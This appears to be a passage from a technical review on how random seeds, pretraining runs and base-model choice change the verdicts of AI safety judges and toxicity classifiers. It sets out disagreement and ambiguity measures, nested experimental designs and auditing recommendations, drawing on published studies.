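kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each judge flags half the inputs, so two judges that flagged at random would agree half the time. On average, two judges actually agree 78% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.78 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.56.

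Kappa depends heavily on how often the judges flag anything. If two judges disagree on 50 of 1,000 messages and each flags 500, kappa is 0.90. If they disagree on the same number but each flags only 50, they would agree on 90.5% of messages by chance, and kappa falls to 0.47. Kappa can therefore be low on ordinary traffic, where harmful messages are rare, even when the judges rarely disagree, so an auditor should report both kappa and the disagreement rate.

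Ambiguity has a different problem. Adding a judge can create a conflict on an input where the others agreed, but it can't remove a conflict that already exists. So ambiguity can only stay the same or grow as judges are added, while the average disagreement rate can go either way:

| Judges included | Ambiguity | Average disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 50% | 33% |
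| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 50% | 27% |
| All five | 50% | 22% |

With many runs the growth can be large. If a share q of all possible runs would flag a given input, two runs disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q), however many runs the auditor does. The chance that M runs include both verdicts is

1 − q^M − (1 − q)^M

If one run in 20 would flag an input, two runs have a 9.5% chance of disagreeing on it. The chance of seeing both verdicts is 23% with five runs and 83% with 35, so the ambiguity of two sets of judges can be compared only if the sets are the same size.

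### Toxicity verdicts that depend on the seed

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured disagreement and ambiguity for toxicity classifiers, which are smaller than most current safety judges. They took a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had already trained to detect toxic language and fine-tuned it 40 times on 4,601 examples from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about social groups. They also fine-tuned ordinary RoBERTa 20 times on 100,000 online comments from the Jigsaw dataset. Within each group of runs, only the seed differed.

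The team then discarded ToxiGen copies whose training error was more than 1.016 times that of a published classifier of the same kind, which left 35 of the 40. The limit for the Jigsaw copies was stricter, at 1.002 times, and left 16 of the 20. Accuracy on ToxiGen's own test data still ranged from 83.4% to 86.8% among the remaining copies.

| Test data | Disagreement, 35 ToxiGen copies | Ambiguity, 35 ToxiGen copies | Disagreement, 16 Jigsaw copies | Ambiguity, 16 Jigsaw copies |
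|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 6.8% | 28.6% | 4.3% | 15.4% |
| DynaHate | 8.4% | 34.1% | 6.0% | 21.8% |
| Social Bias Frames | 8.7% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 24.4% |
| HateXplain | 8.4% | 31.9% | 8.5% | 26.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 34.2% | 6.9% | 23.9% |

Gomez and colleagues summarise this by saying that about 30% of verdicts could change with the seed. They call the measure arbitrariness, but it is ambiguity as defined above, so the figure depends on the number of copies. On HateXplain, the two sets of copies had almost the same disagreement rate, but ambiguity was five points higher for the larger set. When the team relaxed its tolerance and admitted a seventeenth Jigsaw copy, ambiguity on HateXplain rose from 26.6% to 30.7%, while disagreement rose only from 8.5% to 8.8%.

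On the 34% of ToxiGen inputs where the copies conflicted at all, the average split was about 14% against 86%, or roughly five copies against 30. A platform that replaced one copy with another would change about 8% of its verdicts, which is a lot for a platform that handles millions of comments. The researchers compare the result to a judge who decides 34% of cases by tossing a coin, but that overstates it, because fair coin tosses on a third of the inputs would change 17% of verdicts.

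Unstable verdicts were more common for texts about some groups than for texts about others. Among the ToxiGen copies, ambiguity was about 35% for anti-LGBTQ texts and 30% for texts hostile to women or men. Among the Jigsaw copies, it was more than twice as high for racist texts as for those hostile to women or men. Each comparison is fair in that it uses a fixed set of copies, but the texts about one group may contain more borderline cases than the texts about another.

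Difficult texts explain only some of the instability. The team used two more datasets in which several people had labelled the same text, and compared texts with unanimous labels to texts with mixed labels. The copies conflicted more often where people had disagreed, even though the training data contained no record of those disagreements. But they also conflicted on many texts with unanimous labels. Unanimity is more informative in one of the datasets, WikiDetox, where at least eight people rated every comment, than in the other, where some texts had only one annotator and so were unanimous by default.

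Verdicts varied less on text from the training data. Two Jigsaw copies disagreed on 1.3% of WikiDetox comments, which were part of the Jigsaw training data, compared with 4.7% to 9.0% on the four datasets in the table. These figures include all 20 copies.

Most errors on unfamiliar text did not depend on the seed. The published ToxiGen classifier was right on only 58.1% of DynaHate, a dataset people wrote to fool such models. If the copies were about as accurate, a disagreement rate of 8.4% means that any two of them shared about nine tenths of their errors. An auditor could not find the source of these shared errors by training copies with more seeds, and the same was true of BERT's failures on passive sentences.

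### Steady accuracy, unsteady treatment of groups

A seed can also change which group of people the errors affect. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned 14 base models to detect toxic text, using 11 seeds for each. They measured fairness with equalized odds, which compares texts that mention a topic such as religion with texts that don't. The score is the larger of two gaps between these sets, the gap in the share of toxic texts caught and the gap in the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged, so it is zero when the sets match on both.

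On HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, DeBERTa-large had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless posts) of 0.79 to 0.80 with every seed, but its equalized-odds gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. By that measure, the same base model and labels gave either one of the best classifiers in the study or one of the worst, depending on the seed.

When Baldini and colleagues first compared the 14 models on HateXplain, the fairest and least fair were about 0.15 apart. Changing only the seed shifted several models' fairness on religion by at least that much, so a ranking based on one run per model would have been mostly luck. On the much larger Jigsaw dataset, the models were about 0.10 apart and changing the seed shifted a model's fairness by at most 0.05, so a real difference between them is more plausible.

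### Recent judges with a steady F1

Some current safety judges look far more stable. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) describe ARBITER, a judge of users' prompts built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. ARBITER writes a short argument that the prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe, then weighs the two and gives a verdict. The researchers trained it separately on three datasets, with three seeds for each, and tested every version on all three datasets. The table gives the average F1 and its standard deviation across seeds, in points.

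| Training data | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.2 (0.31) | 84.2 (0.41) | 71.8 (0.27) |
| WildGuardMix | 81.9 (0.10) | 89.1 (0.20) | 68.0 (0.84) |
| ToxicChat | 78.9 (1.08) | 73.4 (0.58) | 82.3 (0.39) |

The standard deviation averages 0.30 points when the test data match the training data and 0.55 when they don't. The comparison is rough because it uses only three seeds, but the difference is in the same direction as in the toxicity results.

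Other teams report similar stability. *RealGuard* (2026) tested a judge in three sizes with three seeds each, and its published test statistics imply that average F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.12 to 0.20 points. All nine runs beat a rival judge, GuardReasoner, but the researchers treated GuardReasoner's score as fixed, when retraining it would also have changed its score a little. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), which adapts ARBITER's method to avoid writing out the arguments, also found generally low deviations over three seeds.

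However, F1 can stay steady while individual verdicts change. The error rates that Islam and colleagues give for one version of ARBITER on WildGuardMix imply that it misjudged about 9.4% of the prompts, so two copies with those error rates could disagree on between none and almost 19% of them.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* measured both quantities, but on ordinary language tasks rather than safety. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points across seeds, but two copies trained with different seeds gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average.

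### Why the average moves so little

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) argues that most seed variation in test scores is noise from the limited size of the test set, and that the models hardly differ in quality. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best runs exceeded 95%. To test whether high-scoring runs produced better models, Jordan split the 10,000 test pictures in half. The runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other.

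The runs got different pictures wrong, but each run's errors were almost independent from one picture to the next, so the changes mostly cancel out in an average. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would have a standard deviation across runs of 0.033 percentage points, compared with about 0.15 on the test set.

For a judge with two possible verdicts, Jordan's analysis leads to a simple check. Suppose a share q of runs flags a certain input. Whether a run gets that input right then has a variance of q(1 − q), which is half the chance that two runs disagree on it. Averaging over n inputs gives, to a close approximation,

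variance of measured accuracy = D/(2n) + V

where D is the average disagreement rate and V is the variance in the runs' true accuracy. The D/(2n) part comes from unrelated changes in individual verdicts and shrinks as the test grows. V remains however large the test is. Jordan also gives a shortcut that uses the error rate in place of D, but it holds only if the runs are well calibrated: of the inputs that 30% of runs call unsafe, about 30% must really be unsafe. The ToxiGen copies were far from that on DynaHate, with an error rate of about 42% and a disagreement rate of 8.4%, so an auditor should measure D directly.

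The check works well on the RoBERTa-large results. The expected figures below come from D/(2n) alone, using the sizes of the public development sets the team tested its models on.

| Task | Items | Disagreement rate | Expected standard deviation | Observed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting duplicate questions (QQP) | 40,430 | 4.0% | 0.07 points | 0.07 points |
| Checking if a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 5,463 | 3.2% | 0.17 points | 0.16 points |
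| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 3,270 | 5.2% | 0.28 points | 0.24 points |
| Choosing a likely cause or effect (COPA) | 100 | 32.4% | 4.0 points | 12.8 points |

On the first three tasks, independent changes in individual answers account for all the variation in accuracy, so no seed was really better than another. On COPA, the spread in accuracy is three times as large as those changes would produce, so some copies had learned the task much better than others.

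The same calculation suggests that small samples don't fully explain the fairness results. HateXplain's test set has 468 posts that mention religion. If 150 of them were harmless, two copies disagreed on 20% of those, and the verdicts changed independently of each other, the false alarm rate would have a standard deviation of 2.6 points and a typical range of about 8 points over 11 seeds. DeBERTa-large's gap ranged over 19 points. The 150 and the 20% are assumptions, but they would have to be badly wrong for independent changes alone to produce such a range.

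Jordan's argument gives good reason to think that a judge's average score on familiar data depends little on the seed, so a developer gains little by training 20 copies and shipping the one with the best test score. Single verdicts can still change with the seed. In Jordan's experiments, two fully trained networks disagreed on about 5% of the pictures. Two judges with the same average score can therefore wrongly block different people's messages, and the stable average doesn't help the people who are blocked.

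On inputs unlike the training data, even average accuracy may change with the random seed. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and estimated that their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Both figures are small, but the copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained differed in accuracy by as much as 66 points on one kind of sentence. The differences were that large because each copy tended to apply a single rule to all sentences of that kind, so its errors didn't cancel out.

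Some fine-tuning is also unstable on familiar data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. The seed effect can therefore differ in size between base models, so an auditor comparing two of them has to measure it for both.

### How many seeds to run

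Before retraining anything, an auditor should run one finished judge twice on the same inputs. A judge that writes out its reasoning may choose its words partly at random, so its verdict can change even when its weights don't. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this for chat models' decisions to refuse or comply. The average flip rate was 19.4% at temperature 1.0, which allows a good deal of randomness in word choice, and still 7.8% at temperature zero, which removes most of it. Judges that output a single word should be steadier, but checking them takes little effort.

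The number of training runs an auditor needs depends on what they want to learn. The table shows how much they can learn from different numbers of runs, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution.

| Runs | Plausible range for the true standard deviation if the measured one is 0.3 points | Chance of seeing both verdicts on an input that one run in ten would judge differently |
|---|---|---|
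| 3 | 0.16 to 1.9 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.18 to 0.86 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.21 to 0.55 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.23 to 0.44 | 88% |

The ARBITER results come from three runs, which can rule out wild instability in a judge but show little else. Five runs per base model are a sensible minimum for estimating the average disagreement rate, because they give ten pairs to compare. Ten runs are better when the judges will face unfamiliar inputs, and 20 are worth the extra compute when a rare kind of run would do serious harm. Small classifiers need only modest compute, and each of the Jigsaw copies took about three and a quarter hours on one graphics processor.

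Each new run should change everything the seed controls, because fine-tuning is usually short, and in Jordan's short training runs, varying one source of randomness alone produced less variation than varying all of them. In the long runs, it made no difference which source varied, and changing a single starting weight by 0.1% caused almost as much disagreement as a new seed.

With several runs on each of two base models, the auditor can separate the effect of the base from the effect of the seed. Suppose two Llama-based copies disagree on 8% of inputs on average, two Qwen-based copies on 6%, and a Llama-based and a Qwen-based copy on 12%. The average within a base model is 7%, so changing the base adds 5 percentage points. If qA is the share of runs on one base that would flag an input, and qB is the share on the other, this excess equals (qA − qB)² averaged over all inputs. It is zero only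 if the base model doesn't affect the chance of a flag on any input. An excess of 5 points could mean that 5% of inputs go from never flagged to always flagged, or that the chance of a flag changes by 50 percentage points on 20% of inputs.

For each test set and each category within it, auditors should report the average F1 and its standard deviation, the average disagreement rate between pairs of copies with the lowest and highest rates, kappa with the share of inputs that each copy flagged, and ambiguity with the number of runs. They should also report how many runs they discarded and by what rule, and should set that rule before looking at the stress tests. If they publish every copy's verdict on every input, other researchers can draw equal-sized sets of runs from those verdicts and compare ambiguity fairly with their own judges.

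## Separating the pretraining run from the fine-tuning run

If a Llama-based judge and a Qwen-based judge disagree by more than their fine-tuning seeds can explain, the difference may come from something about the two companies' models, such as the text each was pretrained on, or from the pretraining seed. D'Amour and colleagues found that the pretraining seed can matter with BERT. If Meta had pretrained the same Llama model again on the same text with a different seed, a judge built on the new weights might also have disagreed with the original one.

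To separate the effect of the pretraining run from that of the fine-tuning run, researchers need several pretraining runs with the same text, architecture and settings. Companies usually release only one run of each model, so most of the evidence comes from small models that researchers pretrained for this purpose.

### The nested design

In a nested design, researchers pretrain a model several times and then fine-tune each pretrained model several times on the same labels. Five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning seeds each give 25 classifiers, which form 300 pairs. The two classifiers come from the same pretraining run in 50 of those pairs and from different runs in the other 250. If the different-run pairs disagree more than the same-run pairs, the extra disagreement comes from pretraining.

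For a single input, let q_k be the share of all possible fine-tuning seeds with which pretraining run k would produce a judge that flags the input, and let q be the average of q_k over all possible runs. The variance of the verdict, counted as 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, then splits into two parts:

q(1 − q) = average of q_k(1 − q_k) + variance of q_k

The average on the right is the fine-tuning variance, V_fine, and the variance of q_k is the pretraining variance, V_pre. Two copies of run k disagree with probability 2q_k(1 − q_k), and two copies of different runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). So

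- disagreement within a run = 2V_fine
- disagreement between runs = 2(V_fine + V_pre)

and V_pre is half the difference between the two disagreement rates.

An auditor needs several fine-tuned copies of each pretraining run to tell whether pretraining or fine-tuning decides a verdict. Suppose every copy of half the runs flags one input and no copy of the other half does, while each copy of every run has an even chance of flagging a second input. With one copy per run, about half the copies would flag each input, and the auditor could not tell the two cases apart. With several copies per run, the auditor would see that copies of the same run always agree on the first input, so pretraining decides that verdict, but often disagree on the second, so fine-tuning decides that one.

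### Correcting for noise

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, used this split to study BERT and warn about an easy mistake in estimating V_pre. The obvious estimate, the variance between runs in the share of copies that flag an input, is too high on average because a share based on a few copies is noisy. With m copies per run, it averages V_pre + V_fine/m. If every copy has an even chance of flagging an input and there are five copies per run, the estimate averages 0.05 even though the pretraining run has no effect.

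Subtracting an estimate of V_fine/m from the variance of the runs' shares corrects the estimate of V_pre. Suppose three pretraining runs have five fine-tuned copies each, and 5, 3 and 1 of the copies flag an input. The shares are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, with a variance of 0.16. The average variance within a run is 0.167, and a fifth of that is 0.033, so the corrected estimate of V_pre is 0.127. Counting pairs gives the same answer without a separate correction. Copies of the same run disagree in 33.3% of pairs and copies of different runs in 58.7%, and half the difference is 0.127.

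The corrected estimate for a single input is rough and can be negative. An auditor who averages over many inputs should keep the negative values, since changing them to zero would bring back the upward bias.

The number of pretraining runs also limits what the results can show, because a hundred classifiers fine-tuned from two runs still provide evidence about only two runs. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method called the Multi-Bootstrap to account for the uncertainty this creates. It randomly samples the pretraining runs and the test items, both with replacement, averages over the fine-tuning seeds within each run, and recalculates the result. Repeating this many times shows how much the result depends on which runs and items the researchers happened to have.

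Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender stereotypes in BERT, with 25 pretraining runs for each. The difference between the methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.13) when they resampled both the runs and the test's 60 occupations. Resampling only the runs lowered p to 0.005, which would have made a doubtful difference look firm.

### Reward models that share a pretraining run

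In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) applied the nested design to reward models, which developers fine-tune on human preferences to score a chatbot's answers. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights), then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task. No run got through all the pretraining text, so the pretraining seed determined which part the model saw as well as its starting weights.

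On held-out data, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate. When comparing summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones agreed with human preferences 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When comparing the helpfulness of chatbot replies, the figures were 69.2% and 0.6 points.

The reward models differed more when the researchers used them to choose answers. A language model wrote several answers to a prompt, one reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the other reward models then scored that answer. They scored it lower than the first model did, and lower still if they came from a different pretraining run. The gap persisted in the larger models. With 16 answers to choose from, two reward models from different pretraining runs selected different answers more than half the time, at every size and on both tasks.

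One simple explanation of the gap is that each score combines the answer's real quality, an error from the pretraining run and an error from fine-tuning. The highest-scoring answer out of many tends to be one that both errors pushed upward. Reward models from the same pretraining run share the first error, so they overrate that answer too, while reward models from another run have neither error. Because the test measures disagreement on answers selected for unusually high scores, it probably exaggerates how often the models would disagree on ordinary text. For a safety classifier, the closest comparison is text that someone has revised repeatedly until it passes.

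Averaging several reward models worked better when they came from different pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often a summary chosen using the reward models beat one from the original summarizer. With the largest reward models, the win rate was 85.3% for a single model, 87.3% for an average of five from the same pretraining run, and 90% for an average of five from different runs. The researchers determined the winners with a bigger reward model trained on the same preferences, which may have shared some errors with the models being tested. They therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, which was not trained on the preference data. Averaging models from different runs again worked better for summaries, but for helpfulness the two kinds of average did not differ significantly.

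Some errors survived the averaging because all five reward models made them. After the researchers trained a summarizer to score well with the mixed group, its summaries were twice as long. Training a chatbot the same way raised the share of its answers formatted as lists to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, so the labels may explain the extra length. The labels don't obviously explain the lists, and the nested design can't either, because all five runs shared an architecture, a source of text and labels.

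### Hate speech classifiers on five BERT runs

Sellam and colleagues released 25 pretraining runs of BERT, called the MultiBERTs, so that other researchers could study differences between runs without paying for the pretraining. In their example, they froze each run's weights and trained a small classifier on top to work out whom a pronoun refers to, using five seeds per run. Accuracy was fairly steady across runs, at 62.6% plus or minus 1.2 points, but the correlation between the model's gender associations and employment statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that range came from the classifier seeds, but they attribute a large part of it to pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues had found a similar range with only five runs.

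In *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024) used five of the MultiBERTs for a task much closer to safety judging. For each of seven hate speech datasets, they trained a classifier on top of each frozen model with three different seeds. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text, varied most on OLID, a set of tweets, where the 15 classifiers ranged from 0.647 to 0.731. On ToxiGen they ranged only from 0.767 to 0.771, perhaps because ToxiGen has by far the most training and test examples.

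The researchers conclude that changing the pretraining run caused more variation than changing the classifier seed. Averaged over the seven datasets, F1 had a range of about 3.0 points across five pretraining runs and 1.7 points across three classifier seeds. But five values usually cover a wider range than three. If the scores are normally distributed, these ranges correspond to standard deviations of about 1.3 and 1.0 points.

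The 1.3 points also include some noise from training the classifier, because the same classifier seed will probably affect different base models differently. Subtracting the variance due to the classifier seed leaves a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 points for the pretraining run. By that estimate, the pretraining run mattered slightly less than the classifier seed, but still enough to affect a ranking of base models. Masud and colleagues compared only F1 scores, so their results don't show how many individual verdicts changed.

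### Refusals in 150 language models

The largest nested experiment on safety behavior tested refusals in chat models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 models from DataDecide, a public collection of models with one billion weights. The models came from 25 data recipes, which are different ways of selecting and filtering pretraining text, with three pretraining runs per recipe. The team gave every model the same further training, called post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. They did this twice per model, with different seeds, producing 150 chat models.

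Each model answered 3,212 harmful prompts 20 times, and WildGuard classified every answer as a refusal or not. This gave each model a non-refusal rate for every prompt. The researchers then correlated these rates across the prompts for each pair of models.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues divided each correlation r by the reliability of the two models' rates:

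corrected r = r / √(ρ_a × ρ_b)

They estimated a model's reliability, ρ, by correlating the rates from its odd-numbered answers with those from its even-numbered answers. Each half has only ten answers, so they converted this correlation, ρ_half, to the reliability of all 20 answers with the formula 2ρ_half/(1 + ρ_half). For example, a correlation of 0.90 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.95. For the models from one data recipe, the reliabilities were around 0.945. Two models with the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.930, which rose to 0.984 after correcting for reliability.

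| What the two models share | Pairs | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different post-training seed | 75 | 0.984 |
| Same data recipe, different pretraining run | 300 | 0.811 |
| Different data recipe | 10,800 | 0.779 |

Switching to another pretraining run of the same recipe lowers the correlation from 0.984 to 0.811, a drop of 0.173. Changing the recipe as well lowers it to 0.779, a further drop of 0.032. The first drop is 5.4 times the second, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 7.2. Most of the uncertainty is in the second drop, which could plausibly be from 0.024 to 0.043. The pretraining run had a clear effect in all 25 recipes.

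The correlations can also be read as shares of variance, if every model's rates vary by about the same amount and the influences simply add up. On that reading, 77.9% of the variation between prompts is shared by all 150 models, 3.2% comes from the data recipe, 17.3% from the pretraining run and 1.6% from the post-training seed.

Every model was trained on the same safety examples, so whatever those examples taught all the models is part of the 77.9%, and the ratio of 5.4 does not compare the base model with the labels. The team also repeated the post-training on three base models with different safety data. The drop between pretraining runs was almost the same, 0.178 instead of 0.175, so the effect does not depend on one set of examples, but this comparison does not measure how much changing the examples affected the refusals. All 25 data recipes come from five groups of large public text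 collections, and the models have the same architecture, so the difference between a Llama and a Qwen model could be much larger than 0.032.

Reusing the same pretraining seed did not reproduce the same model. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed, and the three versions correlated at only 0.844 after post-training. That is much closer to the 0.814 correlation between models pretrained with different seeds of that recipe than to the 0.985 between models that shared a pretraining run. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting small rounding differences grow during training. An auditor who wants to rebuild a judge later should save the base model's weights, because the seed and training code are not enough.

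WildGuard's mistakes could have inflated the results, because two models from one pretraining run often write nearly identical answers and WildGuard may misjudge both in the same way. In one check against human labels, only about 53% of the answers it classified as non-refusals were non-refusals. Two of the researchers therefore labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. With their labels, the correlation was still 0.156 higher within a pretraining run than between runs, compared with 0.203 higher with WildGuard's labels on the same answers. The 95% interval for the difference with human labels is 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is probably real, but its size is less certain than the main results suggest.

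### Why the overall refusal rate divides differently

The data recipe affects how often a model refuses much more than it affects which prompts the model refuses. The table leaves out the variation common to all 150 models and shows how the rest divides.

| Source of the difference | Which prompts a model refuses | How often it refuses overall |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 14% | 49% |
| Pretraining run | 78% | 32% |
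| Post-training seed | 7% | 19% |

The two columns measure different things. If one model answers every prompt five percentage points more often than another, their overall rates differ but the correlation between them is still 1. And two models can both answer 30% of prompts overall while answering quite different ones. A model's non-refusal rate on prompt i can be written as

rate = u_i + a + e_i

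where u_i is the average rate for that prompt across all models, a is the model's general tendency to answer, and e_i is its own peculiarity on that prompt. The correlation across prompts ignores a, because adding the same number to every rate doesn't change it. Averaging over 3,212 prompts keeps a but cancels most of e_i, since the peculiarities go in both directions. The results fit a pattern in which the data recipe mainly shifts a, while the accidents of a pretraining run mainly change e_i.

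The shares of the overall rate are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 12% to 70% for the data recipe, 16% to 59% for the pretraining run and 11% to 37% for the post-training seed. The total they divide is also fairly small. After a correction for WildGuard's errors, the 150 models answered between 21% and 36% of the prompts. Still, the pretraining run matters enough to reverse some comparisons between data recipes. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe.

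An auditor of safety judges could also find that the labels mainly set how many messages the judges flag, while the pretraining run mainly affects which ones.

### A case where fine-tuning mattered more

Zhong and colleagues found the opposite balance. They pretrained BERT ten times at each of five sizes and fine-tuned each resulting model five times, giving 50 copies of each size. The table shows how often two copies differed on MNLI, the sentence-pair task that McCoy and colleagues also used. The last column is V_pre as a share of V_pre + V_fine, calculated from the two disagreement rates.

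| Size of BERT | Disagreement within a run | Disagreement between runs | Share due to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 7.2% | 10.7% | 33% |
| Base | 8.5% | 10.6% | 20% |
| Large | 8.6% | 10.1% | 15% |

Changing only the fine-tuning seed changed 7% to 9% of the results, and also using a new pretraining run added only 1.5 to 3.5 points. Zhong and colleagues found that the fine-tuning variance was two to eight times the pretraining variance across three tasks. In Chang's refusal experiment, by contrast, the pretraining run accounted for about 92% of the variance that it and the post-training seed caused together.

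Zhong and colleagues repeated the analysis using the probability each copy assigned to the correct answer, instead of scoring each answer as right or wrong. Fine-tuning still had the larger effect, so the right-or-wrong scoring does not explain the difference.

Model size doesn't explain the chat models' larger pretraining share either. In Zhong's experiment, the pretraining share fell as BERT grew, so if size were the only difference, the billion-weight chat models should have had an even smaller share. In Chang's experiment, the correlation between runs dropped by about 0.20 to 0.21 for models with 150 and 300 million weights, and by 0.17 for the billion-weight models from the same data recipe.

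The base model probably matters more when the test data is less like the training data. Zhong's figures come from test data of the same kind as the training data, so the labels largely determined the results. Eisenstein's reward models had very similar accuracy on familiar data and differed more on answers chosen for high scores. But difference from the training data can't be the whole explanation, because the safety examples in Chang's post-training included prompts of the same general kind as the test. In D'Amour's BERT experiment, both tests were unlike the training data, but the pretraining seed accounted for about 17% of the variance in scores on HANS and nearly half on sentences with a meaningless negated phrase.

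The seeds also controlled different things in the two experiments. A BERT classifier needs a new output layer, so Zhong's fine-tuning seeds changed that layer's starting weights as well as the order of the examples. Chang's post-training seeds changed only the order. Part of the difference may come from the random new layer. If so, a safety judge that writes "safe" or "unsafe" should vary less with its fine-tuning seed than one with a new output layer, and a larger share of its variation would come from pretraining. Freezing the base model should have a similar effect, since fine-tuning then cannot remove the differences between pretraining runs.

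The task may also matter. MNLI has hundreds of thousands of labeled examples and a fairly definite question. In Eisenstein's experiments, reward models for factual accuracy gained little from mixing pretraining runs. The researchers suspect that all of them learned the same easy strategy of favoring short summaries. A judge trained to spot one narrow kind of harm might likewise depend less on its pretraining run than one trained on a broad policy.

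No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, but the materials to do so are public. Zhong and colleagues also tested their MNLI models on HANS and released the predictions, so a researcher could calculate the pretraining share on unfamiliar sentences without training any models. A researcher could test this more directly by fine-tuning the three DataDecide runs of one recipe as safety judges, with at least five seeds each, once with a new output layer and once with written verdicts. Comparing the judges on familiar and unfamiliar messages would show how much each factor contributes.

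### Limits for current safety judges

The models in these experiments are smaller than Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. Eisenstein's largest has three billion, Chang's has one billion, and BERT has a few hundred million. Computing time is the main obstacle to testing larger models. Chang's team needed about 745 processor-hours to pretrain one billion-parameter model, and they cite an experiment in which each run of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on an older type of processor.

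Refusals also differ from a judge's verdicts. A chat model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, and its refusal rate depends on how it writes as well as on what it has learned about harm. A judge only has to classify existing text, and it is trained directly on labels for that task. This might make a judge less sensitive to its pretraining run than a chat model. The effect on F1 was modest in the hate speech experiment, which is the closest to a safety judge, but that experiment used frozen BERT models and did not compare individual verdicts.

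For a commercial base model, an auditor usually has only one pretraining run and cannot separate the effects of chance in that run from the effects of the company's choices of text and design. Comparing a Llama-based judge with a Qwen-based one can still show how much the verdicts depend on which of those two models the developer uses, but not that Meta's or Alibaba's pretraining data caused the difference.

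## Changing the base model while keeping the harm labels fixed

A base swap compares judges fine-tuned from different base models on the same labels. Several teams have run base swaps, usually to pick a base model for a new judge, so they report which version scored best and say little about where the versions disagreed.

### How to run a base swap

1. Fix the labeled examples, the policy text and the number of passes through the data, and choose base models of about the same size.
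2. Train at least five copies on each base model, changing only the fine-tuning seed.
3. Using validation data, set each copy's threshold so that all the copies wrongly flag the same share of harmless items, such as 5%.
4. Run every copy on familiar and unfamiliar test inputs, and save its score and verdict for each input.
5. Compare the verdicts input by input. Subtract the average disagreement between copies on the same base model from the average disagreement between copies on different ones.

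Adjusting thresholds can make two judges match on only one of two error rates, the share of harmless items wrongly flagged or the share of harmful items missed. If both judges wrongly flag 5% of harmless items, but one catches 90% of harmful items and the other 80%, the first is better at telling harmful text from harmless text. Matching the rate of wrongly flagged items requires plenty of harmless items in the validation set. With 1,000 of them, a measured rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

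The two judges' flag rates usually stop matching on unfamiliar inputs, because one judge may, for example, give higher scores to anything about medicine. The auditor should first compare the judges at the thresholds from step 3, since those are the settings users would encounter. The auditor should then set new thresholds so that both judges flag the same share of these inputs, which doesn't require correct labels. If most of the disagreement disappears, the base model mainly affected how strict the judge is. If it remains, the base model affected which inputs the judge treats as harmful.

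The saved verdicts also allow a direct calculation. Let a be the share of inputs that only judge A flags, and b the share that only judge B flags. Then

disagreement = a + b = |a − b| + 2 × min(a, b)

|a − b| is the gap between the two flag rates, and 2 × min(a, b) is the disagreement from opposite choices, where each judge flags something the other passes. Suppose A flags 12% of inputs, B flags 9%, and they disagree on 7%. Then A alone flags 5% (a) and B alone flags 2% (b), so 3 points of the disagreement come from A being stricter and 4 from opposite choices.

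Even when a paper reports only error rates, the difference between two judges' rates on harmful items is the minimum share of those items on which they disagreed. The same is true for harmless items.

### What else changes with the base model

A new base model brings other changes with it, and any of them could alter the verdicts.

| What changes | How it could affect verdicts | How to check |
|---|---|---|
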